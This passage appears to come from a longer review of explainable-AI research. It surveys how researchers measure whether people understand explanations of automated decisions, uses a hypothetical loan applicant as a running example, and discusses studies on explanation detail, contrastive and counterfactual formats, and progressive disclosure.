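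Preferences are still worth collecting, because people may ignore an explanation they dislike, and they have a claim to information they consider important even if it doesn't improve their decisions. But people can prefer explanations that they use less well. Szymanski and colleagues, whose experiment Schmude and colleagues discuss, found that lay users disliked textual explanations but performed better with them than with the visual ones they preferred. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026) describe a similar result from India, where Wadhwa and colleagues showed community health workers different styles of message from a health chatbot. The workers preferred stories to plain information, but the stories led them to rely on the chatbot uncritically in ambiguous cases.

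One reason for this is that people enjoy hearing what they already believe. Seven of the nurses and doctors interviewed about alerts wanted explanations that fitted their own way of thinking, and a senior doctor preferred one method because "it fits with my ground truth". Such an explanation is quick to check and pleasant to read, but if the doctor and the system are wrong in the same way, it will make both errors harder to notice. Four participants said that a plausible explanation could also challenge their view, but an experiment would have to establish whether it does so in practice. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026), researchers who tested several kinds of explanation for skin diagnosis found that the benefits and risks also varied with the user's expertise.

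Consulting people before designing an explanation does not guarantee a good one. Bertrand and colleagues, whose work Schmude and colleagues summarise, interviewed experts and customers about an automated financial adviser, used the interviews to develop explanations of its recommendations, and tested them in a large survey. The explanations that showed how much each feature had contributed did not improve customers' understanding or help them judge how far to trust the advice.

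## How can one tell whether an explanation has been understood?

Bertrand and colleagues would not have known that their explanations had failed to help customers if they had not tested them. Most researchers who develop ways of explaining AI systems skip this step. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in the Scopus database. Only 253 used terms for human testing or feedback in the title or abstract, and 128 of those, 0.7 per cent of the total, had tested an explanation with people. The true share must be higher, because a paper can report a user study without mentioning it in the title or abstract.

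For a newer count, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to answer questions about the contents of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They found user studies in 11 per cent. The researchers checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88 per cent of them. They left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. An earlier survey of 300 papers, which Suh and colleagues cite, found user studies in one in five. These counts cover different sets of papers, but in all of them the large majority of researchers had not checked whether anyone understood their explanations.

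Of the papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues counted, 56 per cent claimed to test faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches the model. This tests soundness, but a reader can misunderstand a perfectly sound explanation. Some studies with people were too crude to be useful. Suh and colleagues found papers that simply asked participants, "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?" Part of the problem may be that people don't know how to test explanations better. When Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, 44 per cent said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality.

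### Eight ways to measure understanding

Researchers can assess perceived understanding by asking people how well they understand an explanation, or measured comprehension by giving them a task that requires understanding it. The sample items below are for someone who has just read the exact rule Rosa's lender uses, including the joint penalty for people who have missed a payment and owe more than $12,000.

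| Measure | Sample item | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction and perceived understanding | "This explanation is sufficiently detailed." "I understand how the lender decides." (1 = strongly disagree, 7 = strongly agree) | None, since these are opinions |
| Comprehension question | "True or false: a missed payment costs some applicants more points than others." | True |
| Predicting the next output | "Ben earns $30,000, owes $13,000, has five years of credit history and has missed no payments. Will the lender approve the loan?" | Yes: 400 + 120 − 130 + 25 = 415, which is above the cut-off of 400 |
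| Saying what would change the outcome | "Which would have got Rosa her loan: owing $2,000 less, earning $9,000 more, or making the payment she missed?" | Making the payment |
| Explaining it back | "Tell a friend in your own words why the lender refused Rosa." | Her debt and missed payment cost her points, and having both cost her extra |
| Scoring a mental model | "List or draw everything the system takes into account, and how." | As many true statements and as few false ones as possible |
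| Critiquing the system | "What is good and bad about deciding loans this way?" | Many are possible |
| Spotting planted errors | "Here are ten decisions with their explanations. Mark any that look wrong." | Marks the applicant who owes $9,000 but got the joint penalty, and leaves the correct decisions alone |

Satisfaction scales are cheap and quick, and researchers can use the same one for almost any system. The best known is the Explanation Satisfaction Scale by Robert Hoffman and colleagues, which includes the statement about detail. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that the scale is widely used but lacks psychometric validation, the statistical checks that a questionnaire reliably measures what it is supposed to.

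Satisfaction with an explanation can be a misleading sign of understanding. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), Shymanski, Brue and Sen asked 189 people to choose the best age for fictional Americans to start claiming their Social Security pension. During practice, one group got useful explanations, such as that a person with a long life ahead should file later to get higher monthly payments. Another group got "placebic" explanations, which only restated that the best age was the one that paid most. The rest got none. In a test without help, people who had received useful explanations missed the best age by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 for the placebic group and 2.87 for those with no explanation. Yet the two groups with explanations were equally satisfied with the AI agent, to within half a point on a seven-point scale.

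The wording of the questions probably explains part of this result, since two of the three statements about satisfaction with the agent were about enjoying it and only one mentioned its explanations. Answers to a separate set of statements, about whether the explanations had helped, correlated weakly with smaller errors in the test. But those answers did not differ clearly between useful explanations and empty ones either. Shymanski and colleagues conclude that people rate explanations highly when they have done well, whatever explanation they received.

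Comprehension questions have right answers, but people can guess them. If half the participants know the answer to a true-or-false question and the other half guess at random, about 75 per cent will be right. If a share *p* of the answers to such a question is correct, and everyone who doesn't know the answer guesses at random, the share of people who know it is about 2*p* − 1. A bigger problem is that a question may test only whether someone has read a sentence.

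Predicting the system's next output, which researchers call forward simulation, requires a person to apply what they have learned to a new case. A reader who had learned only that the lender refuses anyone who owes more than $12,000 would get Ben's case wrong. The test needs a balanced set of cases, because if the lender approves 80 per cent of the applicants in it, someone who always answers "approve" will score 80 per cent.

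People can also predict well without being able to say what the system is doing. Baer and colleagues showed 200 people wavy lines that an AI had supposedly sorted into two classes, with a heatmap meant to mark the part of the line that determined the class. That part was a peak in one class and a valley in the other. After 20 practice cases with feedback, participants predicted the class of 20 more. Those whose heatmaps marked exactly the right place were correct 69 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. But only 14 of these 51 people could name the pattern, and some of those who made accurate predictions described the wrong one. The average is also misleading, because some people did very well and others hardly better than chance. Participants' ratings of the explanations were related to their accuracy only in this group, and not among people whose heatmaps were partly in the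 wrong place, who most needed to notice that something was wrong.

Asking people what would change the outcome comes closest to testing what a refused applicant wants to know, but it favours explanations that already describe such a change. A letter telling Rosa that she would have got the loan with debts of $12,000 or less gives her the answer to a question about debt, while a list of the features with the most weight doesn't. Anik and Bunt (2026), in *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI*, note that such tasks are hard to standardise across explanation types and suggest using a small set of comparable changes.

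When people explain the system in their own words, they reveal misunderstandings that nobody thought to write a question about. But this also tests how well they express themselves, as with the car mechanic who began a sentence about the Austrian employment algorithm and gave up. Scoring the answers also takes judgement. Two members of Baer's team sorted all 200 descriptions of the pattern into correct, incorrect and none, and initially agreed on 86.5 per cent. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, is (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement). Here it was 0.745, where 1 would be perfect. Some participants had only repeated what was on the screen, for example that the AI "focused on the hot areas", and a generous scorer can mistake such an answer for understanding.

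A mental model is a person's own picture of how the system works. To score one, a researcher lists the facts that a correct picture would contain and compares the person's statements with the list. The lender's rule has about six such facts: the four features, the joint penalty and the cut-off. Suppose Ana states four of them and nothing false, while Joe states five of them and three things that are untrue. Completeness is the share of the listed facts that a person states, which is 67 per cent for Ana and 83 per cent for Joe. Soundness is the share of the person's statements that are true, which is 100 per cent for Ana and 63 per cent for Joe. A single combined score would hide this difference. The scores also depend on who wrote the list. Rosa may need only one of the six facts to plan her next application, but if she knew only that one, her completeness score would be low.

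Asking people to critique the system is the measure closest to what a community member has to do, since a resident arguing about automated lending doesn't need to predict anyone's score. It is also the hardest measure to mark. Anik and Bunt tried it with 32 people who had read explanations of a system's training data, and found that they drew different but defensible conclusions from the same information. Anik and Bunt add that people can name plausible strengths and weaknesses without understanding much.

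Practitioners who check a system's output need to notice when it is wrong, so planting errors in the output is a good way to test them. The test can overstate their vigilance, because people who expect mistakes look harder for them than they would during ordinary work. Counting only the errors they catch is also misleading, since a person who marks every decision as wrong will catch them all.

### Feeling that one understands

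People often believe they understand something in much more depth than they do, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Most people, for example, would say they know how a zip works until someone asks them to explain it. This is a particular risk with explanations of AI, because a clear explanation of one decision can make the whole system feel familiar. Shymanski and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Michael Chromik and colleagues in which people read local explanations (explanations of individual decisions) that were not enough to understand the system. The participants, especially those without expertise in the subject, still rated their understanding highly, but their ratings fell after they took a test.

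Researchers can measure that fall by asking for the same rating before and after a set of questions. A large fall means that the explanation had created more confidence than understanding. But people can learn something and still lower their rating, as some of Schmude's participants did.

Another method is to ask how confident people are in each answer and compare this with how often they are right:

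overconfidence = average confidence − percentage of correct answers

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues measured confidence and accuracy in 200 people in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. On questions that the explanations answered, average confidence was 72 on a scale from 0 to 100, and people were right about 64 per cent of the time, a gap of 8 points. On questions that the explanations left open, confidence was still 67, but even with the best type of explanation only 39 per cent of people were right. The gaps are approximate, because a confidence of 67 on a slider doesn't exactly mean that someone expects to be right 67 per cent of the time, but the second gap is far too large to be explained by how people use sliders.

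### When the explanation contains the answer

In *You do understand that people don't trust technology?* (2026), McCall, Carreira and colleagues tested explanations of trusted execution environments with 966 people in two surveys. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a computer that keeps a program and its data separate from everything else on the machine. Participants imagined joining a medical study or buying a smart-home device that would protect their data in this way. They read an explanation of two or three sentences, which stayed on the screen while they answered true-or-false questions.

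In the first survey, half of the explanations ended with a sentence saying that the protection holds even when other software on the computer behaves maliciously. One question was whether an employee from another team could get at the data by installing a malicious program. Among people whose explanation had the extra sentence, 87.8 per cent correctly said no, compared with 74.0 per cent of the others. Another question was whether a member of the research or development team could steal the data and sell it. They could, because they are authorised and the protection keeps out only unauthorised people. No explanation stated this outright, and the extra sentence did not help. Of those who had read it, 53.8 per cent answered correctly, compared with 60.6 per cent of those who had not. Overall, 87 per cent of participants knew that team members could access the data, but only 57 per cent concluded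 that they could also misuse it.

The second survey added answers to frequently asked questions, one of which mentioned that Android phones check a PIN inside such an environment. When McCall and colleagues showed people these answers on a separate page, 89 per cent correctly answered a question about this fact, against 26 per cent of people who saw no such answers. On the question about a thief inside the team, 60 per cent answered correctly with the page and 70 per cent without any such answers, although the drop was statistically significant in only one of the four scenarios. A test with only the PIN question would have shown the large improvement but missed this possible decline.

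There are other ways to read these results. The easier questions were mostly about what the technology protects against and the harder ones about its limits, so people may have trouble with limits in general rather than with inference. McCall and colleagues say that their surveys can't separate these two possibilities. A suspicious person could also answer the theft question correctly without reading anything. Some of those who got it right may have just distrusted the company, and a reassuring explanation could have led them to give a wrong answer.

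It is still fine to state the important facts directly, as McCall and colleagues recommend. If the aim is for people to know that malicious software can't reach their data, 87.8 per cent is a good result. But it is evidence only that people learned that fact or found it on the screen, not that they understood how the protection works. To test understanding, a researcher can take the explanation away and ask about a case that the text doesn't mention. Such questions matter even more when comparing two versions, because if only the longer one contains the answer to a question, its readers will almost certainly do better on that question. A fair comparison therefore needs questions that neither version answers word for word.

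### When people infer what the explanation never said

A reader can learn everything in an explanation and then add something false to it. Most tests miss this because their questions cover only what is in the explanation. Xuan and colleagues therefore let people answer "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation".

Each participant saw four kinds of explanation for models that predicted a person's risk of a chronic disease. For each kind, they answered one question that the explanation settled and one that it left open. For example, one bar chart showed how important each feature was to the model overall. People could use it to tell whether glucose was the most important feature, but not whether a higher body mass index would raise the predicted risk, because the bars didn't show the direction of a feature's effect.

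| Explanation | Correct on what it stated | Something it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Chart of how the prediction changes with two features | 85% | Whether those two features mattered most |
| Bar chart of feature importance | 68% | Whether a higher value raises or lowers the risk |
| Counterfactual | 53% | Whether the features it mentions mattered most |
| The full model, as a formula or decision tree | 50% | The combined effect of several features |

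Four of the eight questions could not be answered from the explanations, yet participants chose "cannot infer" less than twice on average. On these four questions, people did best with the counterfactual explanation, at 39 per cent correct, and significantly worse with the other three. Random guessing would have given 33 per cent. The two charts were the easiest to understand, and people also rated them as the easiest, but people still read too much into them.

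Xuan and colleagues used simple models whose workings they could check, and all the explanations were true of them, so the false beliefs came from what readers added. A sounder explanation would not have prevented them. One limitation is that "cannot infer" was the right answer to every open question and to no others, so a generally cautious person would do well on those without noticing anything about the explanation. Adding a few statements that sound doubtful but do follow from the text would fix this.

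Rosa's letters invite similar mistakes. Suppose the lender tells her only that it would have approved the loan if her debts had been $12,000 or less. A tester could ask her whether these statements are true, false or impossible to judge from the letter:

- "Your debt counted against you more than anything else did."
- "If you get your debts down to $12,000, the lender will approve you next year."
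- "The lender refuses everyone who owes more than $12,000."

Applicants can't tell from the letter whether any of the three is true, though many would probably say all of them are. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) lists what ten kinds of explanation state and what they leave out, which can help with writing such questions. It proposes pairing explanations so that each supplies what the other omits, for example by adding the weight of each feature to a counterfactual, but the researchers had not yet tested the pairs with people. Anik and Bunt also advise asking about an explanation's main limitations instead of testing recall.

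### Accepting what is right and rejecting what is wrong

For a practitioner, understanding is mainly useful if it leads to better decisions about when to follow the system. Each time a loan officer checks an output, there are four possibilities:

| | Officer accepts | Officer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Output is right | *a* | *b* |
| Output is wrong | *c* | *d* |

Appropriate reliance means accepting the output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. False trust is the share of wrong outputs among those the person judges correct. In terms of the four counts:

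appropriate reliance = (*a* + *d*) ÷ (*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*)

false trust = *c* ÷ (*a* + *c*)

Suppose a bank tests two explanations, A and B, on 100 risk estimates, 70 of them right and 30 wrong. The figures below are invented.

| | No explanation | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted (of 70) | 56 | 63 | 63 |
| Wrong outputs accepted (of 30) | 24 | 27 | 9 |
| All outputs accepted (of 100) | 80 | 90 | 72 |
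| Appropriate reliance | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| False trust | 30% | 30% | 12.5% |

A only makes officers more willing to accept outputs. They accept 90 per cent of both the right and the wrong ones, so their false trust is 30 per cent, the same as the system's error rate. With B, they accept just as many right outputs but only a third as many wrong ones. A would still score higher if the bank measured trust by how often officers accept the output, with 90 acceptances against 72.

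Version A also seems to improve appropriate reliance slightly, from 62 to 66 per cent. This happens because most of the outputs are right, so accepting more of them raises the score even for an officer who can't tell which ones are right. An officer who accepted every output would score 70 per cent, more than officers did with version A. Any figure for appropriate reliance therefore needs the score for accepting everything beside it.

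False trust can also be a misleading measure. An officer who accepts only one output, which happens to be correct, has a false trust of zero but is no use to the bank. The figure also depends on how often the system fails. If a system is wrong 5 per cent of the time, accepting every output gives a false trust of only 5 per cent. Comparing two explanations fairly requires using the same cases for both and reporting false trust together with the number of correct outputs that people rejected.

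### How many people a test needs

Suppose 75 per cent of readers answer a question correctly after reading the current letter, and the lender hopes that a new version will raise this to 85 per cent. With 20 readers for each version, 15 and 17 correct answers would match these percentages exactly, but a difference of two people could easily be luck. The number of people needed for each version is roughly

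*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares of correct answers. The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5 per cent, which means accepting a 5 per cent chance of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to a power of 80 per cent, which is the chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Putting in the numbers gives 7.84 × (0.1875 + 0.1275) ÷ 0.01, or about 247. The lender should therefore plan for about 250 people per version, and 500 in all.

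The size of the difference matters most, because the formula divides by its square. Detecting a rise from 75 to 80 per cent would take about 1,100 people per version, while a rise from 75 to 95 per cent would take about 50. Fifty people who each answer five questions can't be counted as 250 people in the formula, because someone who misunderstands the letter is likely to get several questions wrong.

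Asking each person many questions still helps, since an average over 20 answers is a steadier measure than a single answer. Baer and colleagues planned for 50 people per group, each making 20 predictions. Assuming that individual scores would have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 17.3 percentage points, they calculated that they would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true drop of 8.6 points. The calculation was for a one-sided test, which looks only for a drop and so needs fewer people than a test for a difference in either direction.

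Scores in the group with perfect heatmaps varied more than that, with a standard deviation of 23.7 points. Accuracy was 6.6 points lower when the heatmaps were 85 per cent correct, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a drop of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Baer and colleagues rightly call this inconclusive. It does not show that the slightly wrong explanations were as good as the perfect ones, because the data could not rule out a substantial loss.

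Many studies are small. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) cites a review of explanations for medical images in which the studies had 8.3 participants on average and 21 at most. A test with eight doctors is too small to show that one heatmap works 10 points better than another, but it can show a designer that a heatmap is confusing, so small rounds of testing are useful while an explanation is still a draft.

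## Does a more detailed explanation give people a better understanding?

More detail can help people understand a system, but a longer explanation takes more effort to read. Someone who gives up halfway may learn less than they would have from a short one, so designers often aim for a moderate level of detail.

Kulesza and colleagues expected the middle option to do best in their test of explanations for a music recommender. They built a working system and played 17 people up to eight songs it had picked for them. The participants were 19 to 34 years old and had no background in computer science. After each song, a researcher asked the participants why they thought the system had recommended it.

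After each participant named five artists, the recommender searched the records of about 200,000 users of the music site Last.fm for the 15 whose listening was most similar, and took 20 more artists from them. It then chose songs by these artists using 100 decision trees, each of which used features such as loudness, tempo and key to predict whether the participant would like a song.

The researchers varied the explanations' soundness (how true each part was) and completeness (how much of the system they covered). The soundest explanation showed a sample of the real trees, the medium one showed a single tree built to imitate them, and the least sound showed a tree with only one feature. The most complete explanation included all 15 similar listeners, the system's confidence in each song and a flowchart of the whole process. The medium one left out the flowchart and showed ten listeners, and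 the least complete showed only five listeners. Everyone also got a full list of the features.

| Soundness | Completeness | Scores for understanding |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Three of the top four |
| Medium | Medium | Mostly among the lowest |
| High | Low | Among the lowest |
| Low | High | Second-highest average |

Each person's score was the number of correct statements they made about the system minus the number of incorrect ones, converted to a scale from 0 to 10. Nobody scored above 8.4. Completeness seemed to help more than soundness. People with the most complete explanations made 5.5 correct mentions of features on average and 4.6 incorrect ones, while the others made 4.3 correct and 6.3 incorrect.

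Only four or five people received each version, and Kulesza and colleagues ran no significance tests. If the explanations had made no difference, a single group would still have taken at least three of the top four places about 12 per cent of the time. The comparison of soundness with completeness is also uneven, because everyone with the least sound explanation had the flowchart, but half of the people with the soundest one did not. The missing flowchart could explain why soundness appeared to help so little.

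The medium version lacked the flowchart and showed only one tree, although the system used 100. The researchers counted it as an error to say that the system followed a single path through a tree, so participants could lose points for believing what they had read. The experiment is therefore better evidence against leaving out the overview and simplifying the mechanism than against medium-length explanations in general.

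Even the fullest explanation left gaps in people's understanding. Every participant assumed at some point that the system used information it did not have, such as the singer's tone of voice. One person had read the list of features several times and still asked whether the computer looked at the lyrics.

### Seeing the formula and trying it out

*Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes a much larger experiment with a system closer to Rosa's lender. The algorithm sorted applicants to a master's programme into four groups, from "strong reject" to "strong accept", by adding up 15 weighted features such as test scores. The researchers recruited 199 people online, about 70 per cent of whom reported little or no knowledge of algorithms.

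One group saw only a list of the features. The others each used one of four interfaces that showed applicants and the algorithm's decisions. Two of the four also showed the algorithm's inner workings, with a bar chart of how much each feature added to an applicant's total and where the cut-offs lay. Two of the four were interactive, so people could change an applicant's details and see whether the decision changed. The other two only let people browse fixed examples.

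Everyone took a 12-question quiz. One question was whether it would help an applicant more to raise their verbal score from 150 to 165 or their quantitative score by the same amount. Most people would guess that better grades help even if they didn't understand the algorithm, so the researchers hid the names of three features and asked what would happen if their values increased.

| What people used | Correct answers (of 12) | Minutes spent |
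|---|---|---|
| List of features only | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Fixed examples | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| Fixed examples with inner workings | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Interactive | 6.9 | 10.0 |
| Interactive with inner workings | 7.5 | 11.9 |

The list of features may have taught people almost nothing, since the sample questions offer two to four answers each and someone guessing would get several right. Cheng and colleagues estimate that interaction added about two correct answers and that showing the inner workings added about one. Simple averages of the four interface groups give smaller gains, of about 1.6 and 0.7. They also state that all four interfaces beat the list, but the fixed examples alone added only 0.55 of an answer, with a standard error of 0.45, a gain that could easily be chance.

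Interaction was more effective, but it took people nearly five minutes longer. Part of its advantage may come from the test. If people used the interfaces to answer the quiz, as Cheng and colleagues describe, someone with an interactive version could enter the applicant from a question and read off the decision. That is useful for an applicant, but it doesn't show that they could predict the next decision without the tool.

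People's ratings of their own understanding did not follow their quiz scores. Interaction raised self-rated understanding by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Showing the inner workings improved scores but did not clearly raise self-rated understanding. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the chart made people aware of how complicated the algorithm was. People with more technical experience rated their understanding higher but did no better on the quiz. Trust in the algorithm was about the same in all five groups, and one participant who thought it reliable was still "uneasy about the idea of a machine making the final decision".

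### When detail makes people feel better informed

People in the admissions experiment learned something without feeling that they had, but the opposite can also happen. In *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2026) gave 32 people explanations of the data used to train AI systems, including how the data were collected, what they contained and what they were meant for. Some explanations were summaries, and others covered the same core content in detail. The participants then assessed the systems and named their strengths and weaknesses.

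Detailed accounts made people feel they understood and had learned more, and led them to rate the systems as fairer and more trustworthy. These accounts took more mental effort, but participants still preferred them. Anik and Bunt conclude that effective transparency comes from giving detail.

Their evidence supports this as advice about what people like. The evidence about what people learn is much weaker, because the only test of understanding was the critiques, which are hard to mark. In their workshop paper on the same experiment, Anik and Bunt also report that participants read some parts of the detailed accounts and skipped others, which may have let people look for support for their first impressions. Someone who reads this way could become more confident without understanding the system any better. However, the detailed accounts did not overwhelm participants on average, since the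 mental effort they took was a moderate 3.5 out of 7.

Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable agency*, looked at which details people wanted. They worked with a reasoning system that draws conclusions such as "this vessel was fishing illegally" from ship-tracking data and written reports. It records every step as a formal proof, which most people would find unreadable. The researchers wrote three rules for shortening the proofs:

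- Cut trivial logical steps and repetition.
- Cut the general rules that connect the evidence to the conclusion.
- Cut background facts.

They applied different combinations of these rules, put the results into ordinary English and had people compare a shorter and a longer explanation side by side. They measured abstraction by the number of causes an explanation listed, which is closer to level of detail.

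The 111 people in the main analysis generally rated the longer explanation higher, including on the statement "I understand why the prediction has been made". But cutting trivial steps and repetition from the fullest version made no significant difference to the ratings, and 65 per cent of people said the fullest version added nothing helpful. People had mixed views on background facts. An explanation of a heatwave warning included the fact that 35 degrees is more than 24 and 25, which people found too obvious to mention, but one participant was glad to learn about the humidity in the explanation of a warning about asthma during thunderstorms.

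The connecting rules were the most useful part. One participant called a fog forecast explanation without these rules "disjointed", because it listed weather conditions but not why they cause fog. One of the five participants with a defence background needed the definition of "illegal fishing activities", because the system's rules can count an activity as illegal fishing even if it involves no fish.

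Blom and colleagues write that the most complex explanation "was not well received", but their ratings show only that people liked it no better than a slightly shorter one. They also used a looser significance threshold than usual, accepting a 10 per cent chance of a false positive in each test, and the ratings measured only how well people thought they understood. Still, the comments are good evidence that two explanations of the same length can differ greatly in usefulness, depending on what the writer has cut.

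### Cutting an explanation down to one comparison

Another way to decide what to cut is to ask what the reader is comparing the outcome with. A contrastive explanation answers "why this and not that?" and leaves out everything that doesn't bear on the difference.

For example, suppose Rosa wants to know why the lender refused her and approved Ben, who earns less than she does. Ben scored 71 points more, and 70 of those points came from her missed payment and the joint penalty it triggered. With Ben's permission, the lender could truthfully answer that she had missed a payment and he had not. It wouldn't have to mention income, which was in her favour, or the cut-off, which was the same for both.

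Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, automatically generated contrastive explanations for programs that choose actions using stored goals, facts and preferences. One such program fetches coffee. A full explanation of why it picked up its own staff card has six parts, including the fact that a colleague with a coffee machine was out of her office. An explanation of why it took its own card instead of a colleague's has two parts: its own card was available, and the program ranks that option higher. In 1,000 randomly generated cases, the contrastive explanations stayed about the same length once the full explanations exceeded ten parts.

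Shorter explanations did not clearly improve understanding in a study by Winikoff. He showed people three scenarios with a pancake-making robot and three with a search-and-rescue drone, along with a full explanation, a shorter contrastive one or none. Among the 104 people in the analysis, those who read contrastive explanations reported more trust in both systems but better understanding in only one of the six scenarios. That one result may be due to chance, because six separate tests, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, would produce at least one false alarm about a quarter of the time. The study also relied on people's own reports and did not test whether they had understood.

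People preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios, the full one in two, and neither in the remaining two. Winikoff suggests that the contrast sometimes didn't match the question people had in mind. In one pancake scenario, the explanation covered why the robot had flipped the pancake with a spatula rather than by throwing it, so it left out that the pancake was ready to flip, which may have been what people wanted to know. In two scenarios, people who read the full explanation were less sure that the system had done the right thing than people who read no explanation.

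A counterfactual explanation can also be more or less informative. If the lender writes to Rosa, "We would have approved this loan if your debts had been $10,000", she can't tell whether $11,000 would have been enough. She could tell from "if your debts had been $12,000 or less", which is almost as short. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (2026), Röber, Goedhart and colleagues compared counterfactuals that give a single value with ones that give a range, using an AI system that estimated the prices of Dutch houses from ten features. Both kinds described how a house would have had to differ for the system to value it at €50,000 less. Other participants got either a list of how much each feature mattered or no explanation.

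The 236 participants first estimated the real prices of 20 houses while seeing the AI's estimate and any explanation they were given. Those who saw counterfactual ranges made significantly smaller errors than those who saw no explanation. Single-point counterfactuals did not reduce errors significantly compared with no explanation, but the difference between ranges and single points was not significant either. The abstract nevertheless describes ranges as clearly superior to the other explanations.

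It is also doubtful that this task measured understanding of the AI. People could have reduced their error just by staying closer to the AI's estimate, and those who had seen ranges chose to rely on the AI more often later in the experiment. The better test came between these two stages, when participants had to predict the AI's estimates for 20 more houses without seeing an explanation first. None of the explanations made a significant difference. Röber and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that explanations may help people interpret individual predictions without enabling them to replicate the AI's decisions.

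### Showing more only when people ask

If some readers want one line and others want the formula, a designer can use progressive disclosure, which means showing a short explanation first and more only when the reader asks for it. The idea comes from early word processors, which hid advanced controls from beginners so they would make fewer mistakes.

In *Progressive Disclosure*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) studied how people reacted to a program that judged how positive a piece of writing was, and then applied progressive disclosure to explanations. The program added up weights for 600 words. One version showed only a meter with the overall result, and the other also coloured each word by its weight. Before trying them, people expected the version with coloured words to be more accurate. After using both to write about an emotional experience, 37 people preferred the coloured words and 37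 the meter alone.

Some people found the colours distracting, although a questionnaire about mental workload showed no difference between the versions. Others preferred the simpler meter because it misled them into thinking the program was more sophisticated than it was. About a quarter of those who chose the meter said that it took the whole text into account, but both versions used the same word-by-word sum.

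The coloured words also caused confusion. In a second study, with 12 students, several could not see why the program treated "I" as slightly negative, although people do tend to use it more when they are in a low mood. Some expected the meter to match the proportion of green words, and were puzzled when it did not. One student correctly worked out from the colours that a strong word such as "upset" could outweigh several mildly positive ones. Another clicked the button for more detail, read the coloured words and tried to click again, hoping for "bullet points to tell me why it works the way it does".

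Springer and Whittaker propose letting people like this student open more detail in steps. The program would first show the meter, then a sentence about how it works, then the few words that mattered most, then all the words, and finally the training data and the model. The proposal is sensible, but they did not test it against showing everything at once.

Anik and Bunt tested progressive disclosure in their experiment on training data. Progressive disclosure did not reliably reduce mental effort, though people felt they had learned more with it. Effort may not have fallen because a reader who opens every section has just as much to read and must also decide what to open. But 32 people are too few to rule out a useful reduction. An experiment that compares two groups of 16 has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about one standard deviation, which is large. If every person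 tries both versions, the experiment has the same chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation.

Progressive disclosure also relies on readers to know when they need more detail. Suppose Rosa's lender first shows her the features that weighed most in its decision and puts the target of $12,000 behind a button. If she stops at the first layer, she may pay off too little before she applies again. Springer and Whittaker suggest that users may benefit from a simple first layer that hides possible errors, because it helps them form a rough idea of how the system works. This might make people more willing to use the system, but those who never open the next layer would be in the same position as the people who misunderstood the meter. The first layer therefore needs to include anything that would change what the reader does.

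That first layer can be more concrete than the later ones. Kulesza's participants went straight to the sheets about particular songs and artists and rarely looked at the flowchart. When they did refer to it, they described the process correctly about half the time, more often than with any other sheet. Kulesza and colleagues suggest starting with the concrete case and letting people "drill up" to the general account.

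### Is a medium level best?

Blom and colleagues summarise a good theoretical argument for a medium level of abstraction, drawn from the philosophers Weatherson and Blanchard. A moderately abstract explanation is specific enough to identify the changes that would have altered the outcome, and general enough to omit details that would not. For Rosa, "your debts would have had to be $12,000 or less" meets this standard. Saying that the lender uses an automated score is too general, and listing her individual card balances is too specific. But this argument concerns which facts to include, and a complicated system may need a long explanation to include them all. René Kizilcec's experiment, which people often cite in favour of a medium amount of explanation, was about trust, not understanding.

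The experiments that measured understanding give the advice mixed support. The medium explanation of the music recommender did badly, but its medium level of detail may have had little to do with that. In the admissions experiment, scores rose with every addition, but 15 features on one screen may not have been enough to overload anyone. If so, the experiment couldn't show where more detail becomes harmful.

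The best evidence in favour comes from Bo, Hao and Lim (2024), in *Incremental XAI*. They explained an AI system that estimated American house prices, using simple formulas as stand-ins for the real model. Each formula multiplied four features, such as the number of bathrooms, by an amount in dollars. There were four versions:

- one formula for all houses
- two separate formulas, one for typical houses and one for unusual houses
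- a basic formula with adjustments for unusual houses, such as $17,000 per bathroom normally and $51,000 more in a large house
- a new formula for every house.

Each of the 160 participants saw 30 houses. For each house, they predicted the AI's price without an explanation, predicted it again with one, and then saw the AI's actual price. Without an explanation, people who had been learning from the single formula were off by $270,100 on average, compared with $172,600 for the other three groups. The average house cost $589,800. With the explanation on the screen, a new formula for every house worked about as well as the two in-between versions. Without it, people did better on unusual houses if they had learned from one of the in-between versions, probably because two related formulas are easier to apply to a new house than 30 different ones. The version with adjustments was also as quick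 to use as the single formula, but people rated all four versions as equally helpful.

The single formula also matched the AI's prices least closely, differing by $68,400 on average, compared with about $50,000 for the in-between versions and $32,400 for the formulas made for each house. People who used it may have done badly because of this larger error rather than because the formula was simple.

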